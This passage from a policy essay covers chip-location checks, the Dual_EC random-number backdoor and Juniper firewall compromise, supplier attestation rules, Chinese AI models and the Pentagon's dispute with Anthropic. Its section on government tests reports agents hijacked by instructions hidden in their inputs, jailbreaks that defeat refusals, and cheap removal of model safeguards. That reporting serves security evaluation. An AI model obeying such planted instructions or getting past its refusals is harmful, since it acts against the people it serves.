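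A nearby chip may reply slowly because the network is busy or the route is indirect. If a chip 500 kilometres from the server takes 20 milliseconds to answer, the test shows only that it is within 3,000 kilometres, the farthest a signal could travel and return at light speed in that time. To narrow the range, the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, or several servers can test the same chip. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer as long as the key stays inside the chip.

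The check therefore depends on the key. The TEE.fail attack extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. Someone who did the same to an AI chip could copy the chip's key to a small computer near the server, then ship the chip to China while the computer passed every test. The checker also has to trust the server's clock and stated location.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip would pass the test because its reported location would be true. Shepardson and Freifeld quote a former White House official who says the defence bill deals with this separately, by having the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

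### Does the bill rule out kill switches?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports the bill, and its paper *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. The paper quotes a clause about mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation.

The clause is weaker than a ban. In Huizenga's version, nothing in the section may "be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch, a geofence (which limits where a chip works) or a mechanism that meaningfully undermines the chip's cybersecurity. The commerce secretary is therefore not ordered to require any of these, but the clause does not forbid it, and another clause preserves the secretary's existing enforcement powers. The later assessments must also consider ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips, which could in principle include disabling them. A court might well decide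 that Congress did not intend to allow kill switches, but an outright ban would be easy to write and would leave less room for doubt.

The supporters have a better case when the location check relies on signal delay. Buyers would know about the check from a published law, whereas a back door is hidden. The check doesn't need to read a customer's data or be able to stop the chip, and the bill doesn't direct the department to require new hardware for it.

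But a delay check gives attackers another target. The chip or its server has to run code that accepts a message from outside and uses a secret key to answer it, and a mistake in that code could let an intruder in. The risk depends on the design. A small program that can only sign a random number is much safer than one that can also change the chip's firmware. Reber's arguments are strongest against controls built permanently into the hardware. He defends software for monitoring chips when it has "the user's knowledge and consent". Under a delay-check rule, buyers would know about the check but could not refuse it and still buy the chip.

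The critics' point about foreign distrust has some support, because the CAC cited the lawmakers' proposals as a ground for summoning Nvidia even though Congress had not yet passed any of them. The requirements would apply only to chips outside the United States, so foreign buyers could reasonably ask why American buyers were exempt. But the sponsors argued in the 2025 text that better detection of smuggling could lead to looser export controls and larger shipments. A buyer who would otherwise get no chips might accept a location check.

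### Which claims outsiders could test

| Claim | Who makes it | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can locate or shut down an H20 remotely | CAC | Repeat the command on another H20, if the CAC published it |
| Nvidia's chips have no back doors | Nvidia | Search for one; a failed search cannot prove the claim |
| The Act forbids kill switches | Supporters | Read the final text |
| Location checks are feasible | Foster; the semiconductor industry's trade group doubts it | Run a trial on chips in known places |
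| A delay check adds no back door | Supporters | Review the code and confirm that chips run the reviewed version |
| A mandate would drive foreign buyers away | Nvidia and other critics | Compare sales before and after, though other export rules would affect them too |

The feasibility claim would be the easiest to settle. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That is hard to reconcile with Foster's account of what Nvidia told him. A trial could place a few hundred chips in data centres at different distances from the servers, including some near the Chinese border, and measure how often a legitimate chip failed the check. A second team could try to make distant chips pass by stealing keys or using faster links. If Nvidia published the code and the results, customers in any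 country could repeat the trial on chips they already own.

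## The Dual_EC random number standard and its possible back door

A chip signs its answer to a location check with a secret key, and Sigstore's workflows create a new key pair each time they sign. These keys must come from random numbers that nobody else can guess. Most developers generate these numbers with a method from a published standard, often one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2006 NIST standardised a method called Dual_EC, which came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Whoever chose the method's two built-in constants could have kept a number that would let them predict its output.

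### Why keys need random numbers

A computer collects a little true randomness from unpredictable physical events, and a pseudorandom number generator uses it to produce as many numbers as programs need. The generator keeps a secret number called its state, computes each output from that number and then updates it. Both steps follow a public rule, so anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, including cryptographic keys.

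Programs also make some of these numbers public. When a browser connects to a website over TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, each side sends the other an unencrypted random value. If the generator is secure, it is infeasible to work out its internal state from a public value.

A predictable generator can undermine signatures as well as encryption. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) point out in *Dual EC* that with one common type of signature, an attacker who predicts a single random number can compute the signer's permanent secret key. The attacker could then put the victim's valid signature on anything.

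### How to predict the next number

Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. The expression *sP* means the point *P* added to itself *s* times. A computer can quickly work out *sP* from *s* and *P*, but nobody has published a practical way to find *s* from *P* and *sP* on the curves that NIST uses.

The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. If the current state is *s*, then

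output = *x*(*sQ*) and next state = *x*(*sP*),

where *x* means the point's first coordinate. Suppose an attacker knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. The attacker uses the output to recover the point *sQ* and multiplies it by *e*:

*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*.

The first coordinate of *sP* is the next state, so the attacker can now calculate everything the generator will produce.

A toy version uses whole numbers in place of points and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. Let *Q* be 10 and *e* be 7, which makes *P* 70. If the state is 23:

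- The output is 23 × 10 = 230, which leaves 28.
- The next state is 23 × 70 = 1,610, which leaves 95.
- The attacker sees 28 and computes 7 × 28 = 196, which also leaves 95.

The attacker can then work out the next output, 95 × 10 = 950, which leaves a remainder of 41. Anyone could find *e* from *P* and *Q* with numbers this simple, but on the real curve, only someone who helped choose the points could expect to know it.

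The real generator also discards the first 16 bits of each output. In the toy version, this is like publishing only the last digit of 28. The attacker tries 8, 18, 28 and so on up to 98, and gets ten possible states. The next output is 41, so the generator publishes 1. Only the state from 28 leads to an output ending in 1, so the attacker knows that 28 was the right guess.

Sixteen missing bits have 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values, and only about half of them match a point on the curve. Shumow and Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They had tested it by replacing *Q* with a point of their own, for which they knew *e*. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

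### What is proved and what is inferred

A suitable *e* exists for the points in the standard. A designer who multiplied one point by a secret number to get the other could easily have calculated *e* and kept it. Shumow and Ferguson claimed no more than this. They did not know how the designer had chosen *Q*, and said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door.

The designer could have removed the doubt by deriving *Q* from the hash of a public string. Nobody would then have known *e*, and anyone could have repeated the calculation. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer working on the standard, asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop, replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for a random private key. That private key is what an attacker would need. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected the safer method and that he was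 not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood the significance of this at the time.

In September 2013 the New York Times, drawing on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default generator in BSAFE, RSA's cryptographic library. Bernstein and colleagues also find a 2007 revision of the standard suspicious. Its official purpose was to protect earlier numbers if a thief stole the generator's internal state, but a simpler change would have done that, and the revision also made the back door work in cases where the 2006 version had blocked it.

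The NSA told the standards committee that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual_EC for its own use and did not object to others choosing different points. These statements could explain why the standard included the NSA's points, but not why the agency stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to choose them or why it would pay a company to make such a slow generator the default.

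The case that the NSA kept *e* is therefore strong, but it is still an inference. Anyone could confirm a published value of *e* with one multiplication, but nobody has published one. The NSA cannot prove that it never had *e* or that it destroyed it.

### How certification spread the weakness

NIST had several warnings about Dual_EC. Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom described the back door in a patent filing in January 2005, and Ferguson reported it to the standards committee the same year. In spring 2006 academic researchers showed that the generator's output was measurably biased. Discarding more bits of output would have reduced the bias and closed the back door, but NIST published the standard that June without this change. Schneier's *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (November 2007) advised readers not to use the generator "under any circumstances". NIST replied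 that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept Dual_EC in the standard.

NIST had made one concession, an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but the standard advised against doing so. At the time, US federal agencies also required cryptographic products to be certified under a standard called FIPS 140-2, and a Dual_EC generator could be certified only if it used the suspicious points listed in the NIST standard.

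The testing laboratories checked whether a product followed the standard, so they could not discover that the standard was unsafe. They also missed an ordinary fault in a certified version of OpenSSL, which failed its self-test whenever a user selected Dual_EC. This suggests that nobody had ever used Dual_EC with that version.

According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, hundreds of certified implementations included Dual_EC. Probably far fewer products relied on it, because most products that included it also offered other generators, and some used one of those by default (NIST, 2014). The important exception was BSAFE, which used Dual_EC by default.

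In September 2013, NIST told users to stop using Dual_EC and conceded that it had not explained in the standard where the points came from (NIST, 2013). It removed the generator from its draft revision in April 2014. Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) describe the final version, which NIST published in summer 2015.

### Tests on real software

An attacker needs to see enough consecutive output to use the back door, and ordinary internet traffic might not reveal enough. Checkoway, Niederhagen and colleagues (2014) tested this on four libraries in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*. They did not know *e* for the standard points, so they replaced them with their own. They then recovered the generator's state from the public part of a connection and decrypted the rest.

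Bernstein and colleagues, who took part in the study, give the longest time that each attack took on a cluster of 16 processors:

| Library | Bits to guess | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 16 | About 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 32 | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft's SChannel | 32, using an earlier connection | 63 minutes |
| SChannel | About 34, using a single connection | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL, with its fault repaired | 16, plus any unknown extra input | About 1 second if the attacker knows the extra input; 83 minutes or more otherwise |

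The attack on BSAFE for C was fast because the library revealed a whole block of output. The Java version revealed only 28 consecutive bytes, so the attacker had to guess two more. OpenSSL mixed in extra data, such as the exact time, whenever a program asked for random numbers.

An attacker could also record connections and decrypt them years later. George said in May 2014 that nobody had yet demonstrated a real attack using their own points, but Checkoway and colleagues had posted their results the month before. The results show what someone who knew *e* could do, but they don't show that the NSA did it.

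### The changed constant in Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software for its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and the US government used these devices to connect offices over encrypted links. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* reconstructs what happened from dozens of versions of the software. In 2012 an intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different point and changed the expected answer in a self-test to match. Anyone who knew *e* for the new point could have decrypted customers' traffic for more than three years.

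Juniper had added Dual_EC in 2008 and believed that two precautions made it safe. One was to use its own *Q* instead of NIST's. This helps only if nobody knows the matching *e*, and Juniper has never explained how it generated its *Q*. The other was to pass Dual_EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden the numbers an attacker needs. But because of a programming mistake, the second generator never ran in the default configuration. The loop that was supposed to run it shared a counter with another part of the program, which had already set the counter to its final value.

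The laboratory that certified ScreenOS had based its approval on the second generator and did not notice that this generator never ran. In the 2008 release, the random values that the firewalls sent unencrypted also grew from 20 bytes to 32, which was long enough for the attack to work. The researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed their own *Q* and decrypted connections from recorded traffic.

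As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. The researchers could not determine from the software alone who the intruder was, or whether anyone had known *e* for Juniper's original point.

The Juniper case shows that one party can use a back door built for another. The intruder only had to change a constant, and the output still looked random, so no test of it could have revealed the change. Juniper distributed the altered software in its official releases, so checking its signature would not have protected customers either. A record of who had reviewed each change to the source code might have exposed the intruder's change sooner.

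### What NIST did differently with its trusted standards

NIST has also produced some of the most widely trusted standards in cryptography. For the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), it invited designs from anyone, published them and gave rival teams time to attack them. It chose a design by two Belgian cryptographers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST later ran a similar contest for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. In 2022 outside researchers used ordinary computers to break two candidates that had reached the later rounds, Rainbow and SIKE, and NIST did not standardise either.

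The NSA's involvement does not by itself make a standard untrustworthy. The agency also designed SHA-2, the family of hash functions that Sigstore and many other signing systems depend on.

Public consultation alone does not explain the difference either, because NIST held a workshop on Dual_EC's draft and allowed six and a half weeks for comments on its own version. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, says that people identified both the bias and the possible back door while NIST was still developing the standard. NIST did not act adequately on these objections.

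In a contest, rival teams have a strong reason to find each other's mistakes, everyone knows who wrote each design, and NIST can drop a design without starting again. The published documents on Dual_EC, however, did not name the NSA as its source, and NIST lacked the expertise to judge it alone. In an internal draft, Kelsey asked for help from "one of the NSA guys" because the mathematics was at the limit of his competence.

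Designers in a contest also have to justify their constants, but a dishonest designer could still try many plausible-looking methods until one gave a weak result. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses how hard such sabotage is, depending on what the public will accept as a justification. For Dual_EC, though, generating *Q* with a hash would have been enough, since trying more values of *Q* would not have made *e* any easier to find.

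After the 2013 disclosures, NIST asked outside experts to review how it wrote cryptographic standards. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, recommends open competitions where appropriate and more technical staff. The committee also says NIST must be able to reject the NSA's advice, although the law still directs NIST to consult the agency. According to Kelsey, NIST would in future name every co-author, require public analysis of algorithms from the NSA and answer every public comment in public. Kelsey doubted that these rules would be enough to prevent another Dual_EC, and thought NIST's own expertise and a change in its culture mattered more.

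### How NIST writes security controls for AI

NIST is now adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, for AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project will cover five uses, including chatbots, AI agents and the work of AI developers. Anyone can join the project's Slack group or send comments by email. NIST had hoped to publish a first full draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026, the project's page listed only a concept paper and an outline for one of the five uses.

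Other guidance has come out faster. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might exceed their instructions. In November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and gave the public 39 days, until 18 December, to comment. That was about a week less than it allowed for Dual_EC.

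This work already has some features that Dual_EC lacked. The October guidance names the NSA as a co-author on its first page, and outsiders can join the discussion of the overlays before NIST has written a full draft. Whether NIST answers their objections will matter more. That could be harder to check in a Slack group, since Kelsey said in 2015 that NIST was still working out how to record informal comments.

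NIST is not choosing between rival sets of controls, and a long contest might not suit them. AI systems and the attacks on them change within months, while an encryption method can stay the same for decades as cryptographers study it. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating for AI security. The October guidance recommends that companies attack their own controls before using them and work with outside auditors. These steps could provide some of the hostile testing that a contest does, but the results would be less useful to others if each company kept them private.

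A Dual_EC-style back door is also less likely in written controls, because an instruction to limit an agent's access does not rely on a secret number. The greater risk is that the authors leave something out or define a term too narrowly. For example, the October guidance does not count an agent's actions as a "control incident" if they result from a deliberately planted back door. There are reasonable grounds for treating such a case as an ordinary cyberattack, and readers who disagree can see the exclusion and object to it.

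The AI guidance is voluntary, so a company that finds a weak control can replace it with a better one. Suppliers who wanted certification for Dual_EC could not replace the standard's elliptic curve points. But voluntary guidance can become compulsory, as it did when the US government based an attestation form for software suppliers on NIST's advice. If agencies write the AI controls into contracts, they could avoid locking suppliers into weak controls by accepting any alternative that a supplier can show is at least as secure.

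## Government rules on suppliers, from signed promises to bans by origin

The attestation form based on NIST's advice was meant to hold everyone who sold software to the US government to one security standard. It relied on suppliers to describe themselves truthfully. A new European Union law requires an outside check for some products, while US officials are considering rules that depend on an AI model's country of origin.

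### What software suppliers signed

In May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds attack became public, President Biden ordered agencies to buy more secure software. NIST then published the Secure Software Development Framework, a list of good practices for software companies. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, told them to use only software whose producer had promised to follow some of those practices. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, OMB had CISA write a common form for these promises, which went through two drafts. The final version, CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024), is dated 11 March 2024.

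A company that signed the form promised four things:

- It builds its software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor login.
- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy.
- It keeps provenance records for its own code and for other people's components, as far as is feasible.
- It checks its software for vulnerabilities and has a process for dealing with them.

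The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the attestation form. Industrial Cyber's *US launches secure software development attestation form to enhance federal cybersecurity* explains that an agency could use the software once it had the signed copy. A supplier could also choose to submit an assessment by an outside firm.

No official routinely checked whether the promises were true. Making a deliberately false statement to the government is a crime, which probably made some executives careful, but the threat is weaker if nobody checks. An honest supplier could also have signed the form and shipped one of TanStack's malicious packages, because the provenance records for those packages were genuine.

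Four days before he left office in January 2025, Biden signed an order that would have required suppliers to send CISA evidence along with the form. CISA would have checked a sample of the promises against that evidence. The White House's national cyber director would have published the results, naming the companies, and could have referred failures to the Justice Department. Trump removed these provisions in June 2025, before they took effect. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) says many in industry concluded that the new administration disliked the form itself.

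### The complaint about paperwork

On 23 January 2026, OMB cancelled the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) calls the process "unproven and burdensome" and argues that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware, but each now decides what to ask of suppliers. An agency may use the old form or write contracts that require suppliers to provide a bill of materials on request.

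Steve Lipner, who heads the software security group SAFECode, disagrees about the burden. He says a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly already follow the practices, and it only had to say so on the form, without a document describing how. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered too little of NIST's framework.

This answer is convincing for large suppliers, but less so for a small company without such a programme, which would have had to build one or admit that it couldn't sign. The form was easy to complete because suppliers only had to make a statement, but that also made it weak, since they could do so without having done much.

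Vought's word "unproven" is fair, because neither he nor Lipner cites any measurement of the form's effect, such as a change in the number of vulnerabilities or break-ins at suppliers that had signed. But the sample checks planned in January 2025 would at least have shown how many suppliers kept their promises. The administration cancelled those checks and then cited the lack of proof as a reason to drop the form.

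Letting agencies choose has some merit, because an agency that runs air traffic control needs stronger assurance than one that publishes farming statistics. But suppliers used to sign once for the whole government, and Lipner expects them to lose time preparing different packages for different agencies. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, predicts more uncertainty for them. An agency with few security engineers may ask for nothing. Vought's memo offers little more on hardware than the form did, since it only points agencies to an optional CISA framework for listing a product's hardware components.

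### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, applies to most hardware and software products on the EU market, whoever buys them. A manufacturer must assess a product's security risks, fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years, and keep technical documents that support its claims, including a machine-readable bill of materials. The manufacturer does not have to publish the bill of materials, but authorities can demand it.

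The list only has to cover top-level dependencies, the packages that the product uses directly. In Cesarano and Monperrus's survey of AI software, such a list would have left out more than half of the packages. A company searching it after the TanStack attack could have missed a malicious package that the product used only through another package.

Who checks the product depends on its class:

| Class | Examples | Who assesses it |
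|---|---|---|
| Default | Most products, including photo editors and games | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, browsers, password managers, routers | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised European standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, hypervisors (which run virtual machines), tamper-resistant processors | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An outside body, or a European certification scheme if the Commission requires one |

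The regulation came into force in December 2024, but most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and send a first warning within 24 hours.

Volunteers who give away software outside any commercial activity have no duties under the act. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have light duties and face no fines. A company that builds free software into a paid product must exercise due diligence over that software. Open-source products in the "important" classes can use self-assessment if their makers publish the technical documents, on the theory that anyone can then check them.

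The Cyber Resilience Act has no separate class for AI. An AI program that people install counts as a product like any other, but a chatbot that customers reach through a browser is mostly outside the act, which covers remote services only when a product needs them to work. If a product is also a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble includes data poisoning among the risks that manufacturers of such systems should consider, but the bill of materials lists software components and need not describe training data.

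For most products, Europe relies on the manufacturer's own statement, as the American form did. Unlike the form, the European rules require the manufacturer to keep evidence on file, and authorities can ask for it, test the product and order it off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European system is closer to the scheme Trump cancelled in June 2025 than to the form. Its effect on product safety will not be known for some years and will depend on how often the authorities ask for the evidence.

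### The draft clause on American AI

While OMB was loosening the rules on how suppliers develop software, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed rules on where their AI comes from. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft AI clause for the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of ready-made contracts through which agencies buy common goods and services. Fox Rothschild (2026) says contractors would have to disclose any AI system they used to carry out a contract, and that GSA could add the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones. The clause would also override a seller's standard licence terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

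GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". The definition is easy to apply to a model that one company trained from scratch in California, but it doesn't settle whether a system counts as American if an American company fine-tuned a Chinese model or trained its own model on data from abroad.

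GSA issued the draft through its routine contract updates instead of the usual rule-making process, which left suppliers only two weeks to comment. After suppliers objected, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and left the clause out of the next update. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported in late March that GSA would consider the clause, then still a draft, for the following update, Refresh 32.

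### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on Chinese open-weight models in American products. They had begun their inquiry in April with letters to companies, including Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They examined three companies closely, Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash.

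Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), from a small news site, reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere had built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The committees did not accuse the three companies of breaking the law.

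The chairs compare these models with Huawei's equipment. American phone companies bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that models could be harder to trace than radios on a tower, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product.

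The part about tracing is convincing, and Composer 2 is a good example. The comparison of costs is weaker. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the warning that removing the models could take years and billions of dollars. But the foreword itself puts replacement at "months of work", and DoorDash told the committees that it could move most uses almost immediately, though one use embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. A company that has wrapped its own software around a model can often switch to another model by editing a few settings, which is not possible with a radio mast.

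Some of the dangers the chairs describe would also remain if the government banned American companies from using the models. The chairs cite an estimate that someone could strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, for about $4,400, and an attack on South Korean banks in which the intruder used a DeepSeek model. Both are reasons to worry about criminals who have the weights. Federal purchasing rules would not bind them, and Airbnb's choice of customer service model does not affect what they can download.

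The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where a model came from, an AI bill of materials and systematic testing of Chinese models. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The administration has discussed a milder option. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. The disclosures would be another form of self-attestation, and someone would need to look for companies that failed to make them.

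### What the government's own tests found

The US government has also tested Chinese models directly. The work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two large differences in security:

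- **Hijacking.** The testers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing its job. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models.
- **Jailbreaking.** The testers used a common trick to get round a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.

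CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported different results the next summer. The testers hid attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents of agents working in a simulated office. For each situation they chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. They then used software that keeps inventing new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but less well than the closed American ones.

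GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software, where nobody had stated a malicious purpose.

To compare models that had taken different tests, CAISI estimated an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. The chance that the model completes the task is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

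On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model completes a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead completes it about 91 percent of the time (odds of 10 to 1). By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

The gap between two models can vary a lot from test to test, which a single score doesn't show. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 got 91.4 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 got 90.9. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. Developers can train on public tests, even by accident, so the private one is probably the better guide for a buyer.

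For the security comparison in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on and the Chinese models without any, because a company that downloads a model gets no filters with it. The results show what a buyer can expect from each product as supplied, but not how the Chinese models would do if the buyer added a filter.

CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers, so its findings may not hold for Z.ai's hosted service. The findings are more relevant to buyers who run the weights themselves. If CAISI published a hash of each file it tested, these buyers could confirm that they had the same file, as buyers can with firmware reviewed under S.A.F.E. They would still not know whether the file contained a back door, because CAISI's tests did not look for one and scanners for back doors remain unreliable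 on large models.

Another difficulty is the tester's independence. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results, he said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department wants American AI to win, so it has an interest in finding faults in rival models, and outsiders can't repeat the private tests. The favourable findings on GLM-5.2 suggest that the staff reported what they found. But in October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials at the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, would move to the White House. The next month, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The House chairs'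 proposal for systematic testing would need a centre that publishes all its findings, including those favourable to Chinese models.

### Origin as a substitute for inspection

A rule based on origin takes little work to apply when the origin is known. An official can find out in minutes where a developer has its headquarters, whereas Britain needed a staff of 38 to inspect one supplier's products.

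Origin also shows who can give the developer orders, which no inspection of a file can reveal. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. An honest developer could later be instructed to help with that work, and might not be free to disclose it.

How much this matters depends on how the buyer uses the model. If a company sends its customers' questions to a service in China, the state could demand the questions or have the operator change the answers. If the company downloads the weights and runs them on American servers, as Airbnb does with Qwen, a later order from Beijing can't alter the file or retrieve the data. The state could still have arranged for something to be planted before the release, and it could cut off future versions. So the argument from legal power is strong for hosted services, weaker for updates and weakest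 for a fixed file that the buyer controls. The House report is mainly about companies that run such files themselves.

A model's country of origin can predict some of its behaviour. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models, and CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese. Other Chinese models are likely to share this fault because Chinese law restricts what a model may say about politics. The law has no such connection with resistance to hijacking, which varied considerably among the Chinese models.

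These rules don't show a buyer whether a given file is safe. An origin rule would reject a harmless copy of Qwen and accept an American model that an attacker had altered on a download site. It would not have stopped the TanStack attack, and a preference for domestic technology would have counted in favour of Dual_EC.

The rule is hardest to apply to models made from other models. Composer 2, for example, was made by an American company, Anysphere, by further training a Chinese base model. An outsider who has the weights of both models can often tell that one was built from the other, but Anysphere's customers don't have Composer 2's weights. Many publishers on Hugging Face also don't name a source model. An AI bill of materials would help with honest suppliers, and perhaps with careless ones if the law made them check where their models came from.

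Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, makes a model's origin still harder to define. The chairs say that Chinese developers used it to copy the abilities of American models. A model trained this way may behave much like the American original while sharing none of its weights. Officials concerned about which government can give the developer orders need to know only that the developer is Chinese, but those concerned about hidden behaviour would want to know about every model that contributed weights or training data, whatever its nationality. The phrase "developed and produced in the United States" doesn't distinguish between these concerns, and a rule-writer would do better to choose one and define origin to fit it.

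Origin seems more useful for deciding what to inspect first than for deciding what to buy. The narrow exceptions in the House chairs' proposal could let an agency use a Chinese model if CAISI had tested the exact file, identified by its hash, and the agency ran that file on its own servers, cut off from the internet. NIST says CAISI already has an agreement with GSA to evaluate AI systems during federal purchasing. Exceptions would also matter to cyber defenders. A Chinese model helped contain a cyber incident involving OpenAI in July 2026, according to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026).

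American suppliers would need inspecting too, and the government does not always treat them as safe. For example, the Pentagon has designated Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, a supply-chain risk.

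## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used two supply-chain security laws to exclude Anthropic's model, Claude. Officials said they could no longer trust the company after it refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. They did not claim to have found any tampering. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

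### How the negotiations failed

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the commercial one. They could use it for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

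In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

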